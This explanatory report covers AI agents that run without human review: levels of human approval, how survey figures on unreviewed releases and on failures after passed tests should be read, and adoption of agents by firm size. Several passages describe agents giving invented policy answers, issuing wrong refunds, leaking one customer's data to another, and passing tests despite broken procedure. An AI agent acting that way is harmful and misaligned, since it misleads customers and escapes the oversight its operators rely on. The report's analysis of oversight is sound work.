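# AI agents without human review: adoption by firm size, and how often customer-facing agents fail

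## What "no human in the loop" and "failure rate" mean

This report uses "AI agent" to mean a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that takes several steps and uses software tools to finish a task. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), found no consensus on the term, and its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists common features instead: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. A customer-facing agent is one whose answers or actions reach a company's customers directly.

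Companies that use AI agents have to decide how much an agent may do before an employee checks the result. Surveys report how many firms have "no human in the loop" and how many have had a failure. Both terms have several meanings, which explains much of the conflict between published figures.

A refund agent at an online retailer shows how the meanings differ. Suppose a customer writes that the wrong jacket has arrived. The language model receives the message and the retailer's instructions on returns. It calls a tool to fetch the order record, compares the record with the complaint, produces a return label, and calls another tool to issue the refund.

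Agents of this kind are already on sale. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said in *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) that agents on its customer-service platform could look up orders and process refunds without human intervention. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* that AWS had added a feature that keeps the agent on a case from start to finish. If a customer is sent the wrong item, the agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates the return address and issues the refund. It brings in a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company has set or the case needs human judgment.

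### Four points at which a person can stand

**Release without human review** means that a new version of an agent goes live because it passed automated tests, without an employee approving it. A new version of the refund agent might have different instructions, an extra tool or a newer language model. The company first tests it in a pre-deployment evaluation, for instance on a few hundred sample complaints with known correct outcomes.

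How much this removes depends on the tests. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had agents in live or pilot use. Fifteen evaluated their agents without a curated set of tasks and expected outputs, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of two versions. A team without such a set has little for an automated gate to check, and a model upgrade that seems routine can still do damage. Some teams kept old language models running because newer ones broke the agent's workflow.

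**Approving an action.** Here the agent is live, and the question is whether an employee must agree before a particular step takes effect. IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement, which translate easily to refunds:

- An employee approves everything the agent does, down to each lookup and each message.
- An employee approves significant steps, such as any payment, so every refund waits for a yes.
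- An employee approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Amazon's refund limit belongs here.
- Nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may audit the agent's actions later.

An agent at the third level issues refunds below the limit without human approval, and an agent at the fourth level issues all refunds that way. At the third level, the limit therefore determines how many refunds need approval. If a retailer requires approval above $500 and sells mostly $40 shirts, the rule almost never applies.

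IMDA drew these levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which describes five roles for an agent's user, from operator (in charge throughout) to observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A firm that drops approval therefore hasn't shown that its agent is better than another firm's. The scheme needs some care in customer service because it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at the retailer is the customer. When a customer clicks "yes, refund my card", the user has approved the action even though no one at the company has.

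**Taking over by handoff.** In a handoff, the customer's conversation passes from the agent to a human employee. With approval, the agent keeps the conversation and waits for permission on one step. A rule, a low confidence score or the customer's own request can trigger a handoff. From 1 January, businesses in California must try to put a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A business can use handoff or approval without the other. For example, a retailer can let its agent pay every refund alone and still offer customers a quick route to an employee, or it can require approval for every refund and offer no route at all.

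**Checking a sample afterwards** means that an employee reads some of the finished conversations. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, uses a refund agent as an example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The CMA wants the business to test the agent before deployment, then have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges with customers, and correct its instructions quickly if, for example, it overlooks an extended returns period. A later review can't stop the agent from wrongly refusing a refund, but the company can still correct that decision and may prevent the same mistake with other customers.

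Software can also do this work. In May 2026, AWS introduced automatic grading of agent conversations against criteria that managers write in plain language (*Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions*, 2026). Other companies combine software with human review. Pan and colleagues found teams that used a language model to score confidence in each response, sent the low-scoring cases to experts, and had people check a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

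A firm can remove the person at any of these points and keep people at the others. If each of the four points is either staffed or unstaffed, there are sixteen arrangements, and only one has no people. The phrase "no human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which points are unstaffed.

Published sources use "human in the loop" and "no human in the loop" in different senses. A column at SiliconANGLE (2026) used "human in the loop" to mean final human approval of any agent behaviour. The CMA asks for a human in the loop who is "actively checking" the agent's decisions, and in its refund example that person reviews exchanges at intervals. VentureBeat's survey research, republished by Machine Learning Times, used "no human in the loop" to mean releasing changes based on automated evaluation alone. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, from the software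 company Atlassian, uses the term for sign-off before risky actions, review of output before it ships, and escalation to a person. The research firm Gartner (2025) asked about "fully autonomous" agents, which it defined as tools that do not require human oversight, but did not specify what kind of oversight.

If a retailer releases new versions of its agent based only on automated tests but has an employee approve each refund, it has no human in the loop by VentureBeat's definition but does have one by SiliconANGLE's. The reverse is true if a manager approves every version and the agent pays refunds without human approval.

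A person at one of these points may also not check the agent's work carefully. An employee who approves 600 refunds an hour, for example, is formally in the loop but has an average of six seconds to review each one. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny, and suggests that companies monitor how often and how fast their reviewers override an agent.

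### What counts as a failure

The refund agent can go wrong in at least six ways, and studies differ in which ones they count.

The most familiar failure is a wrong answer, such as when the agent tells a customer that the returns period is 14 days when it is 30. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy. These are hard to catch because the customer has no reason to doubt them.

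A wrong action changes something in the world, such as when an agent refunds the wrong amount or refuses a refund that the law requires. The CMA tells businesses to check that an agent's decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. A wrong action can follow from a wrong answer, but an agent may also describe the policy correctly and then refund the wrong order.

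An agent can also break procedure and still reach the right outcome. For example, it might correctly refund a customer $60 without first verifying the order. A test that compares only the final refund with the expected refund will score this run as a success, which is called a false-pass. An evaluator who also checks the steps would count it as a failure.

In a data leak, the agent reveals information to someone with no right to it, such as by giving one customer another customer's address. The conversation may otherwise go well, and the customer who received the address may never mention it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed agents retrieve confidential data, which they could leak.

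A request is unresolved if the customer doesn't get what they came for, even if everything the agent said was true. Companies often track the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee, but this counts a customer who gives up in irritation as contained. In June 2026 an AWS newsletter relayed the argument that containment is an "empty stat" and that companies should measure resolution instead. Companies may also classify handoffs differently, either as failures or as the agent correctly recognising cases beyond its remit.

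A rollback is a company's decision to withdraw a live agent or return to an earlier version. It may follow one bad conversation, thousands of them, or a budget cut. Surveys of rollbacks count companies or agents, not conversations. A high figure could mean that the agents perform poorly or that managers are quick to notice problems.

One conversation can contain several of these failures, so adding the separate rates for wrong answers, wrong actions and broken procedures would count some conversations two or three times.

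### Failures per firm and failures per conversation

The per-conversation failure rate is the share of customer conversations in which the agent fails. It can be very different from the per-firm failure rate, which is the share of companies that report at least one failure in a period.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails in one conversation, and *n* the number of conversations in a year. If failures are independent, the chance that all *n* conversations go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is

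1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an agent fails once in 10,000 conversations, a retailer with 5,000 conversations a year has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999^5,000) of at least one failure that year. A retailer with 100,000 conversations a year and the same agent is almost certain to have at least one, and should expect about ten.

| Conversations a year | Chance of at least one failure, at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one failure, at 1 in 100,000 |
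|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

In the last column, the retailer with 100,000 conversations has a 63% chance of a failure, against 39% for the small retailer, although the larger retailer's agent is ten times as reliable. Larger firms can therefore report more failures than small ones even when their agents are as good or better.

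The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose half the firms in a survey report at least one failure in a year. If each firm had 5,000 conversations, the agents failed in about one in 7,200. If each had 100,000, they failed in about one in 144,000. The survey figure is the same in both cases, so readers need the number of conversations to work out the failure rate. Real volumes do vary this much. Of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 43% served hundreds of users, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day.

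Reliability, as engineers define it, has the same dependence. Pan and colleagues follow a standard definition from 1990, under which a system's reliability is the chance that it runs without failing over a given length of time and under given conditions. By that measure, the agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 61% chance of going a year without a failure at the small retailer and almost no chance at the large one.

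The assumption that failures are independent is weak. Software failures tend to cluster, because one faulty instruction affects every customer who asks about the same thing. If failures came in batches of 50 and still averaged one in 10,000, the small retailer's chance of any failure in a year would drop from 39% to about 1%, and the large retailer's would drop to about 18%. Each batch, however, would affect 50 customers. Clustering therefore lowers the per-firm rate but makes each reported failure worse, and a yes-or-no survey question cannot measure that severity.

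Firms can also report only the failures they notice. An employee who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 50, but a 1% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000. A company that reads none has to wait for complaints, so it may truthfully report no known failures and look better in a survey than a competitor that checks carefully.

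### Firm size and the people who answer surveys

Surveys usually measure a firm's size by its employees or annual revenue, and the cut-offs vary. Gartner surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees, so its results exclude small firms. Size is at best a rough guide to exposure, because calculating exposure requires the number of conversations, which neither employees nor revenue gives. A shop with 20 staff that sells phone cases online may handle more customer queries than a shipbuilder with 5,000.

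Many of the available figures also come from self-selected samples, in which respondents chose to take part and were not drawn at random from all firms. Pan and colleagues distributed their questionnaire through an AI conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks. They received 306 valid responses, of which 86 concerned agents in live or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some results rest on even fewer answers. The finding that 74% rely on people to evaluate the agent's output is based on 31. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably skews towards the researchers' own networks, and they advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* likewise describes the VentureBeat survey's 157 respondents as self-selected and the findings as directional.

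Self-selection probably inflates adoption figures, because people who build agents are more likely to answer questions about them. Its effect on failure figures is harder to guess, since a manager whose agent recently embarrassed the company may be more likely to respond, or less. For a random sample of 157 firms, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That margin means little for a sample of volunteers, because adding more volunteers does not make the sample more like the firms that did not respond.

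## Surveys on releasing changes without human review

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies in June, July and August 2026 about releasing changes without human review. In June, 34% of respondents said their organisation already let AI agents release some low-risk changes based on automated tests alone, compared with 27% in August. VentureBeat's headline figures are higher (66% in June, 75% in July and 56% in August) because they also count firms that were still building toward such releases. The three headline figures also leave out different respondents, so they can't be compared directly.

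### Who answered

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports the June results, which cover 157 people at organisations with 100 or more employees. Of the respondents, 37% worked at firms with 100 to 499 employees, 27% at firms with 500 to 2,499, and 36% at larger firms. Technology and software companies employed 23% of respondents, and retail and consumer companies employed 15%.

VentureBeat calls the respondents technical leaders, but only 8% were directors of engineering or IT, and another 8% were chief information, technology or security officers. Product and programme managers made up 15%, consultants and advisers 10%, and "other" 37%. Most had a say in buying AI (38% made the final decision and 34% recommended or influenced it), but people who buy AI may not know whether an engineer approves each release. Consultants may have answered about a client's practice.

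The July sample was smaller, with 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a news briefing from a customer-experience consultancy. The August sample had 140, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* by VentureBeat's reporter Plumb (2026). The July and August respondents were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so a difference between the months doesn't show whether any firm changed its answer.

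VentureBeat has a commercial interest in the subject. It runs VB Transform, a conference for companies that build agents, and presented the June findings there, as it disclosed in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. This interest may help explain the dramatic headlines, but it is no reason to doubt the counts.

### What VentureBeat asked

Respondents were asked whether their organisation would let an autonomous agent deploy "a code or system change" to production (live use) based on automated evaluation results alone. They could answer that they already allowed this for low-risk agents or changes, that they were engineering their systems to allow it within 12 months, or that they ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The August results also separately list firms that do not deploy autonomous agents and respondents who were unsure.

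This question is about releases, so a firm's answer is weak evidence of how its agents treat customers. A retailer could answer yes because a coding agent updates its stock pages whenever the tests pass, even if an employee approves every refund. VentureBeat's 66% therefore can't be used to estimate the share of companies whose agents serve customers unsupervised.

Respondents may also interpret "low-risk" differently. One firm might count a spelling correction on a help page, while another might include new refund instructions. None of the published answers covers high-risk changes, so a company that lets agents release any change would be grouped with one that allows only spelling corrections.

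It is also unclear what respondents meant by "agent". In a separate VentureBeat survey of 101 people, 71% said a quarter or fewer of their deployed "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own, and only 10% said most could. VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* describes the other "agents" as single-prompt chatbots. The two surveys had different respondents, but VentureBeat recruited both groups in June at firms of the same minimum size.

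### Large and small firms in June

VentureBeat split the June sample at 2,500 employees. The larger firms had slightly higher rates of both release without human review and failures. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| June 2026 | 2,500 or more employees (57 respondents) | 100 to 2,499 employees (100 respondents) | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
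|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow release without human review, or are building toward it | 70% | 64% | 6 points | −9 to +21 |
| Had an agent or feature that passed tests and then failed a customer | 54% | 48% | 6 points | −10 to +22 |

For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

In the first row, the standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/57 + 0.64 × 0.36/100), or about 7.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 15 points either side of the observed 6-point difference. The same calculation gives a margin of about 16 points for the second row.

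Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes an effect of firm size. Even if VentureBeat had sampled respondents at random, the first result would be consistent with anything from a 21-point lead for large firms to a 9-point lead for small ones. Either gap would have disappeared if four of the 57 people at large firms had answered differently. A survey would need roughly 1,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six points.

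The same arithmetic means the June survey doesn't show that firm size makes no difference. Its results are compatible with a 15-point gap in favour of large firms, which would be important.

In its full June report, VentureBeat gave the sizes of the two groups and called the figures by company size directional. It still concluded that the usual assumption, that large regulated organisations keep a human in the loop longest, was "backwards" in this sample. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* left out the group sizes and used the split to warn leaders that risk varies by company size, with larger enterprises moving fastest and failing more, a warning the survey doesn't support.

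A real gap in failures between larger and smaller firms would also be hard to interpret, because larger firms tend to have more customer conversations and so more chances of at least one failure. The survey excluded firms with fewer than 100 employees, so its results for "smaller" firms offer no evidence about a business with 20 staff.

### Putting the three surveys on one base

August's 56% excludes firms that do not deploy autonomous agents, while June's 66% includes them. Plumb gives August results on both bases. Of all 140 August respondents, 27% (about 38 people) already allowed release without human review for some low-risk agents, 20% (28) were building toward it, 35% (49) ruled it out, 16% (22) had no autonomous agents and 2% (3) were unsure. The first two groups total about 66 people, which is 56% of the 118 respondents left after excluding firms without agents, but 47% of all 140,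 the figure comparable with June's 66%.

As a share of all respondents, the figure fell from 66% in June to 47% in August, almost twice the drop in the headline figures.

The June figure is harder to convert to the August base because the June report doesn't give the number of firms without autonomous agents. Its three published answers leave about 12% of respondents unaccounted for. The June figure stays at 66% if all of these respondents had agents but were unsure, and rises to 75% if none had agents.

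| Measure | Base | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow release without human review for low-risk agents or changes | All respondents | 34% | 27% |
| Building toward it within 12 months | All respondents | 33% | 20% |
| Either of these | All respondents | 66% | 47% |
| Either of these | Firms with autonomous agents | 66% to 75% | 56% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | All respondents | 22% | 35% |
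| Passed tests, then failed a customer | Firms that run pre-deployment evaluations | 54% | 61% |

(The June components add up to 67% because of rounding.)

July's 75% is a share of only the firms with autonomous agents. The July result could therefore be identical to June's, and the apparent rise from 66% to 75% may only reflect a change in which firms were counted. August's result differs from both.

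Most of the fall between June and August was in plans to release changes without human review. The share of all respondents who were building toward this dropped by 13 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 23). The share who already allowed it dropped by about 7 points (95% interval from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 4). That makes sense, since dropping a plan is easier than changing how engineers already work.

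### Why the August figure fell

Among firms with autonomous agents, support for release without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, which VentureBeat describes as statistically significant. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain changes this large in groups of about 100. But a significance test assumes random samples, and it can't distinguish firms changing their minds from different firms responding.

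Plumb considers one such change, the rise in final decision-makers on AI purchases from 44% of the sample in July to 53% in August. Support also fell among final decision-makers at firms with autonomous agents, from 88% to 61%.

In July, decision-makers were keener on releasing changes without review than respondents as a whole, at 88% against 75%, so the figure for the other respondents must have been about 65%. If each group had kept its July views, August's larger share of decision-makers would have raised the overall figure to about 77%. The change in seniority therefore can't have caused the fall.

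Other differences between the samples could explain the fall in support for unreviewed releases. The August survey reached different decision-makers from the July survey, perhaps at different kinds of firm. In the same two surveys, use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and companies seldom adopt software that quickly. Unless VentureBeat changed the question, it is more likely that the August survey reached a noticeably different set of firms, with more OpenAI customers among them. If so, the change in firms probably also explains some of the fall in support.

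Spending plans also suggest that firms did not swing sharply back toward human approval between July and August. VentureBeat asked which single reliability investment would grow most over the next year, and 31% chose human review workflows in July and 30% in August. A sharp swing would probably have led more firms to plan for reviewers' time. This is weak evidence, since the question doesn't measure amounts of money and a firm that keeps its existing reviewers needs no new budget.

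The low month may also reflect real caution. Plumb rules out Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development as a trigger, because he published it on 12 September, after the survey. She adds that the data do not establish what caused the shift. It's too early to say that companies are returning to human approval, because only one month was low and each survey used a new sample.

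### Agents that pass tests and then fail customers

VentureBeat also asked respondents whether, in the past 12 months, their organisation had deployed an agent or language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a customer-facing failure. In June, 50% said yes, including about a quarter who had seen it more than once. In July, 49% said yes, including 24% who reported more than one case. In August, 61% said yes.

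The August figure covers only firms that run pre-deployment evaluations. The June report attributes its 50% to organisations that run evaluations in one sentence and to organisations in general in the next passage. The second reading is more likely, because the published answers add up to 100% only when they include organisations that run no pre-deployment evaluations. In those answers, 50% had a failure, 36% did not, 8% run no such evaluations and 6% do not know. The split by firm size also gives 50%, since 54% of 57 people and 48% of 100 people come to about 79 of the 157.

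The August figure excludes firms that run no evaluations. Excluding the 8% of such firms from the June sample raises its figure from 50% to 54% (50/92), which reduces the rise between June and August from 11 points to 7. If the August sample had a similar share of firms without evaluations, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 18, so the surveys don't establish that failures became more common over the summer. In all three samples, about half of firms or somewhat more reported a failure.

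A failure in VentureBeat's survey could be an incorrect output, a broken workflow or what VentureBeat calls a quality incident. One wrong sentence to one customer counts the same as a month of wrong refunds. The question also covers any feature built on a language model, such as a tool that summarises product reviews, not just agents. The results can't be converted into a per-conversation failure rate, because VentureBeat did not ask how many conversations the systems handled.

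In June, half the firms reported a failure, but only 34% allowed release without human review. At least 16% of firms therefore had a failure without currently allowing such releases. At many of these firms, an employee presumably approved the version that failed, so the 50% should not be attributed simply to removing human review.

Agents that pass a test can still fail in ordinary ways. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* notes that an agent chooses its own sequence of steps, and a series of plausible steps can still end badly. The agent may find the right account but update the wrong field, or call five tools correctly and leak sensitive information at the sixth. The article also cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that measurements from controlled settings may not carry over to live use, where prompts, users and operating conditions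 differ.

Even a realistic test must also be large enough to detect rare failures. Suppose the retailer tests the new version of its refund agent on 300 sample complaints, and the agent handles every one correctly. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about once in 20 attempts, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. A perfect score therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 5,000 conversations a year, a 1% rate means 50 failures. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 test cases without an error.

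A customer-facing failure after a passed test is therefore weak evidence that the test was bad. Telling good tests from poor ones would require knowing how often agents fail after passing, which a yes-or-no question about the past year doesn't measure.

### Firms with a past failure

VentureBeat's July report, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, found that firms which had already had such a failure were more likely than others to be removing human review. Renascence's headline puts the figure at 85% of firms with a failure, presumably including those still building toward removing review. VentureBeat takes the result to mean that a failure speeds up the move to autonomy.

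If 49% of firms had a failure, and 85% of those were removing review compared with 75% overall, then about 65% of the other firms were removing it. A 20-point gap would be larger than chance usually produces in a random sample of this size. The estimate is rough because the 49% covers all respondents, while the 75% covers only firms with autonomous agents.

Part of the gap may result from how the survey questions were set up. A firm that runs no pre-deployment evaluations can't report an agent that passed them and then failed, so it is always counted in the group without a failure. It also has no automated tests on which to base a release. In June, 8% of respondents ran no such evaluations. If the share was the same in July and none of these firms was removing human review, the figure for the remaining firms without a failure would be about 77%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to about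 8, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 108.

The scale of a firm's AI use could account for more of the link between failures and automation. A company that runs 40 agents and updates them weekly has many more chances for an agent to fail, and a much stronger reason to stop waiting for an employee to approve each update, than a company with one agent and two updates a year. Failures and automation would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

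Some firms may have had failures because they had already dropped human review, which would reverse the causation VentureBeat suggests. VentureBeat asked about past failures and current policy in the same questionnaire, so the order of events is unknown.

Heavy use of agents, with pressure to release quickly, seems a better explanation than VentureBeat's because it also fits the July report's finding that firms with a past failure trusted automated tests much less than other firms did. It would be odd for those firms to drop the reviewer because they had come to prefer the tests. VentureBeat's reading is still plausible, since managers might reasonably decide that the approval step adds delay and catches little if an employee approved the version that went wrong. Surveying the same firms again a year later could test these explanations, by comparing firms of similar size and AI use that did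 and did not have a failure in between.

### Trust in automated tests

Only 5% of June respondents said they fully trusted automated evaluation. VentureBeat calls this a paradox, because 66% allow or are building toward releases that rely on it.

The question's wording weakens the paradox. VentureBeat asked which limitation most reduced respondents' trust in automated evaluation. The most common answer was poor alignment with real-world outcomes (29%), followed by bias or inconsistency (21%), lack of explainability (18%) and data leakage or privacy (17%). The 5% are those who named no limitation. Most engineers could name a limitation even of tools they rely on every day. The same respondents gave their evaluation tools an average of 3.8 out of 5 across satisfaction, ease of implementation and value for money, which doesn't suggest deep distrust. A manager can, without contradiction, believe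 that tests miss some problems and still release a low-risk change based on their results.

In July the share with full trust rose to 13%, and the share citing poor alignment with real-world outcomes fell to 19%. About 14 of 108 respondents had full trust, compared with about 8 of 157 before. If both samples were random, the rise would be just large enough to be statistically significant, and the fall would be just too small. According to VentureBeat, the growth in trust came mainly from firms that had not had a customer-facing failure. Some of those firms may have good tests, but others may have had little traffic or may not have noticed their failures.

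### Checks on live answers

Whether a firm notices a problem after release depends partly on what it monitors. In a June VentureBeat survey, 23% of respondents said they ran automated, real-time checks on whether the agent's answers were correct. Another 51% monitored only whether the system was working, using measures such as uptime and request logs. The rest reviewed outputs from time to time or did not know.

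System monitoring misses the failures that matter most to customers. For example, when a refund agent misstates the returns period, the request still completes quickly, no error appears in the logs, and every indicator looks normal.

In June, 26% of respondents expected human review workflows to be their fastest-growing reliability investment, compared with 16% for automated evaluation pipelines. VentureBeat says this contradicts the plans to remove human approval, but a firm could do both by having the employees who approve releases read finished conversations instead. This would make sense if reviewers learn more from real customer conversations than from test scores.

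Some firms have dropped human approval for some agents without replacing it with real-time software checks. In June, 34% of respondents already allowed low-risk agents to be released without human review, and 77% did not report real-time checks on answers. These shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents, or about 17 firms, were in both groups. The overlap could be as high as 34%, if none of the firms that had dropped human approval checked live answers.

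## Surveys of agent adoption by firm size

Large firms are more likely than smaller ones to use AI agents. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure was 22%, almost the same as in 2025. Official surveys in the US, the EU and the UK also find more AI use at large firms, but they mostly ask about AI in general. None of them shows how often firms of different sizes require an employee to approve an agent's actions.

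### What McKinsey measured

The figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). McKinsey ran the survey online in May and June, and 1,719 people in 97 countries responded. The comparison by size covers 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more and 1,035 at smaller ones. If both groups were random samples, the 18-point gap would have a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 23 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it, though it could easily explain VentureBeat's six-point gap. McKinsey says its participants represent the full range of regions, industries and company sizes, but doesn't say it chose them at random.

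McKinsey defines agents as able to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. The survey asked about 11 business functions, such as IT or marketing and sales, and an organisation counts as scaling if it has reached that stage in at least one. The previous edition, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), described scaling as expanding the deployment and adoption of agents within at least one function.

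That definition sets no minimum, so a company that extends an invoice-checking agent from two accountants to ten counts as scaling, as does a company whose agents handle a million customer conversations. The definition also doesn't depend on human oversight, so an agent that waits for approval at every step counts the same as one that never does.

| Use of AI agents | $1 billion or more, 2025 | $1 billion or more, 2026 | Under $1 billion, 2025 | Under $1 billion, 2026 |
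|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting or experimenting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No use of agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

At large organisations, the share with no agents fell by three points, while the share at the trial stage fell by ten. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from organisations expanding their existing use of agents. The gap between large and small organisations is narrower for any use of agents (73% against 59%) than for scaling. Any use may be the more relevant measure for customers, because they can encounter an agent during a pilot.

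McKinsey has better grounds than VentureBeat for comparing its surveys over time. It reports in a footnote to its headcount findings that 552 people answered in both years and that their answers matched the pattern in the full sample.

The $1 billion cut-off is a bigger limitation, because the 22% for "smaller organisations" averages over everything from a café with four staff to a supermarket chain with $900 million in sales. Singla and colleagues used finer bands for AI programmes in general. Nearly half of respondents at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue had reached the scaling phase, compared with 29% at companies with less than $100 million. If agents follow the same pattern, the figure for the smallest firms is below 22%. McKinsey also weighted its results by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for uneven response between countries but not between firm sizes.

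Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether organisations had determined how and when a model's output needs a human in the loop. They compare the answers of "high performers" with everyone else's. High performers are the roughly 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and describe its value as significant. They don't break the answers down by firm size, and a company could answer yes even if it had determined that most outputs need no check.

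### Official surveys

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 20% had done so by early May 2026. Use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In retail, where refund agents would be most useful, only about 14% of firms used AI. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, a dashboard of the same Census data up to August, shows that use ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

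Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that AI use among EU enterprises with at least 10 employees rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 19.95% in 2025, as reported in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) breaks down the 2024 figures by firm size.

*Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), draws on 38,637 survey responses from June 2026, a response rate of 26.7%. The survey gives firms a list of technologies, such as large language models and image processing, and counts any firm that uses at least one as using AI. It does not report on agents, though the ONS says it is exploring ways to measure "agentic workflows".

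*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the only survey here that covers both agents and human checking. Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees and asked to speak to the person responsible for technology. DSIT then weighted the answers to match the population of firms by size and sector.

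| Survey | What it counts | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey), 2026 | Scaling AI agents in at least one function | 22% (revenue under $1 billion) | 40% (revenue of $1 billion or more) |
| U.S. Census Bureau, to May 2026 | AI in any business function | Under 20% (1 to 4 employees) | 37% (250 or more) |
| Eurostat, 2024, from Inzonex | Any AI technology | 11% (small) | 41% (large) |
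| ONS, June 2026 | Any listed AI technology | 28% (0 to 9 employees) | 49% (250 or more) |
| DSIT, early 2025 | Any AI technology | 14% (5 to 9 employees) | 36% (large) |

Large firms lead in every row, usually by a factor of about two or more. Only the first row is about agents.

DSIT found that 16% of firms used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all firms. This estimate is now old and was uncertain even at the time. Only 59 firms in the sample used agents, too few for a useful comparison by size. In follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, very few people could explain how agentic AI worked, so some respondents may have used an agent without knowing it or called a simpler tool an agent.

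DSIT also asked how much human input or checking firms applied to AI outputs or decisions. Among AI users, 67% reported significant checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. The share reporting at least some checking was 87% among both large firms and the smallest firms, and 77% among mid-sized firms. This is the best available evidence against small firms generally checking less. It is weak evidence about agents, though, because 85% of the AI users had language tools and only 7% had agents. An employee normally reads a chatbot's draft before sending it, but an agent may message a customer without any employee reading the message.

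### Why estimates of AI use run from 18% to 78%

Surveys of executives give much higher figures for AI use than official statistics do. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with the central banks' survey teams to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, and that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use it. Their main results cover AI use and its effects on jobs and productivity, not agents or human approval.

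The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. The Census figure for late 2025 was 18% and the executives' figure was 78%. Every firm counts equally in the Census figure, whereas the executives' figure is weighted by employment, so it approximates the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of jobs. If they all used AI and no other firm did, counting firms equally would give 0.9% and weighting them by employment would give 56%.

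Census Bureau data suggest that differences in samples and units of analysis explain only part of the gap, although Allen thinks they are the main reason for it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the other causes Allen lists, such as question wording, who answers the questions, and pressure on senior leaders to report that their firms use AI.

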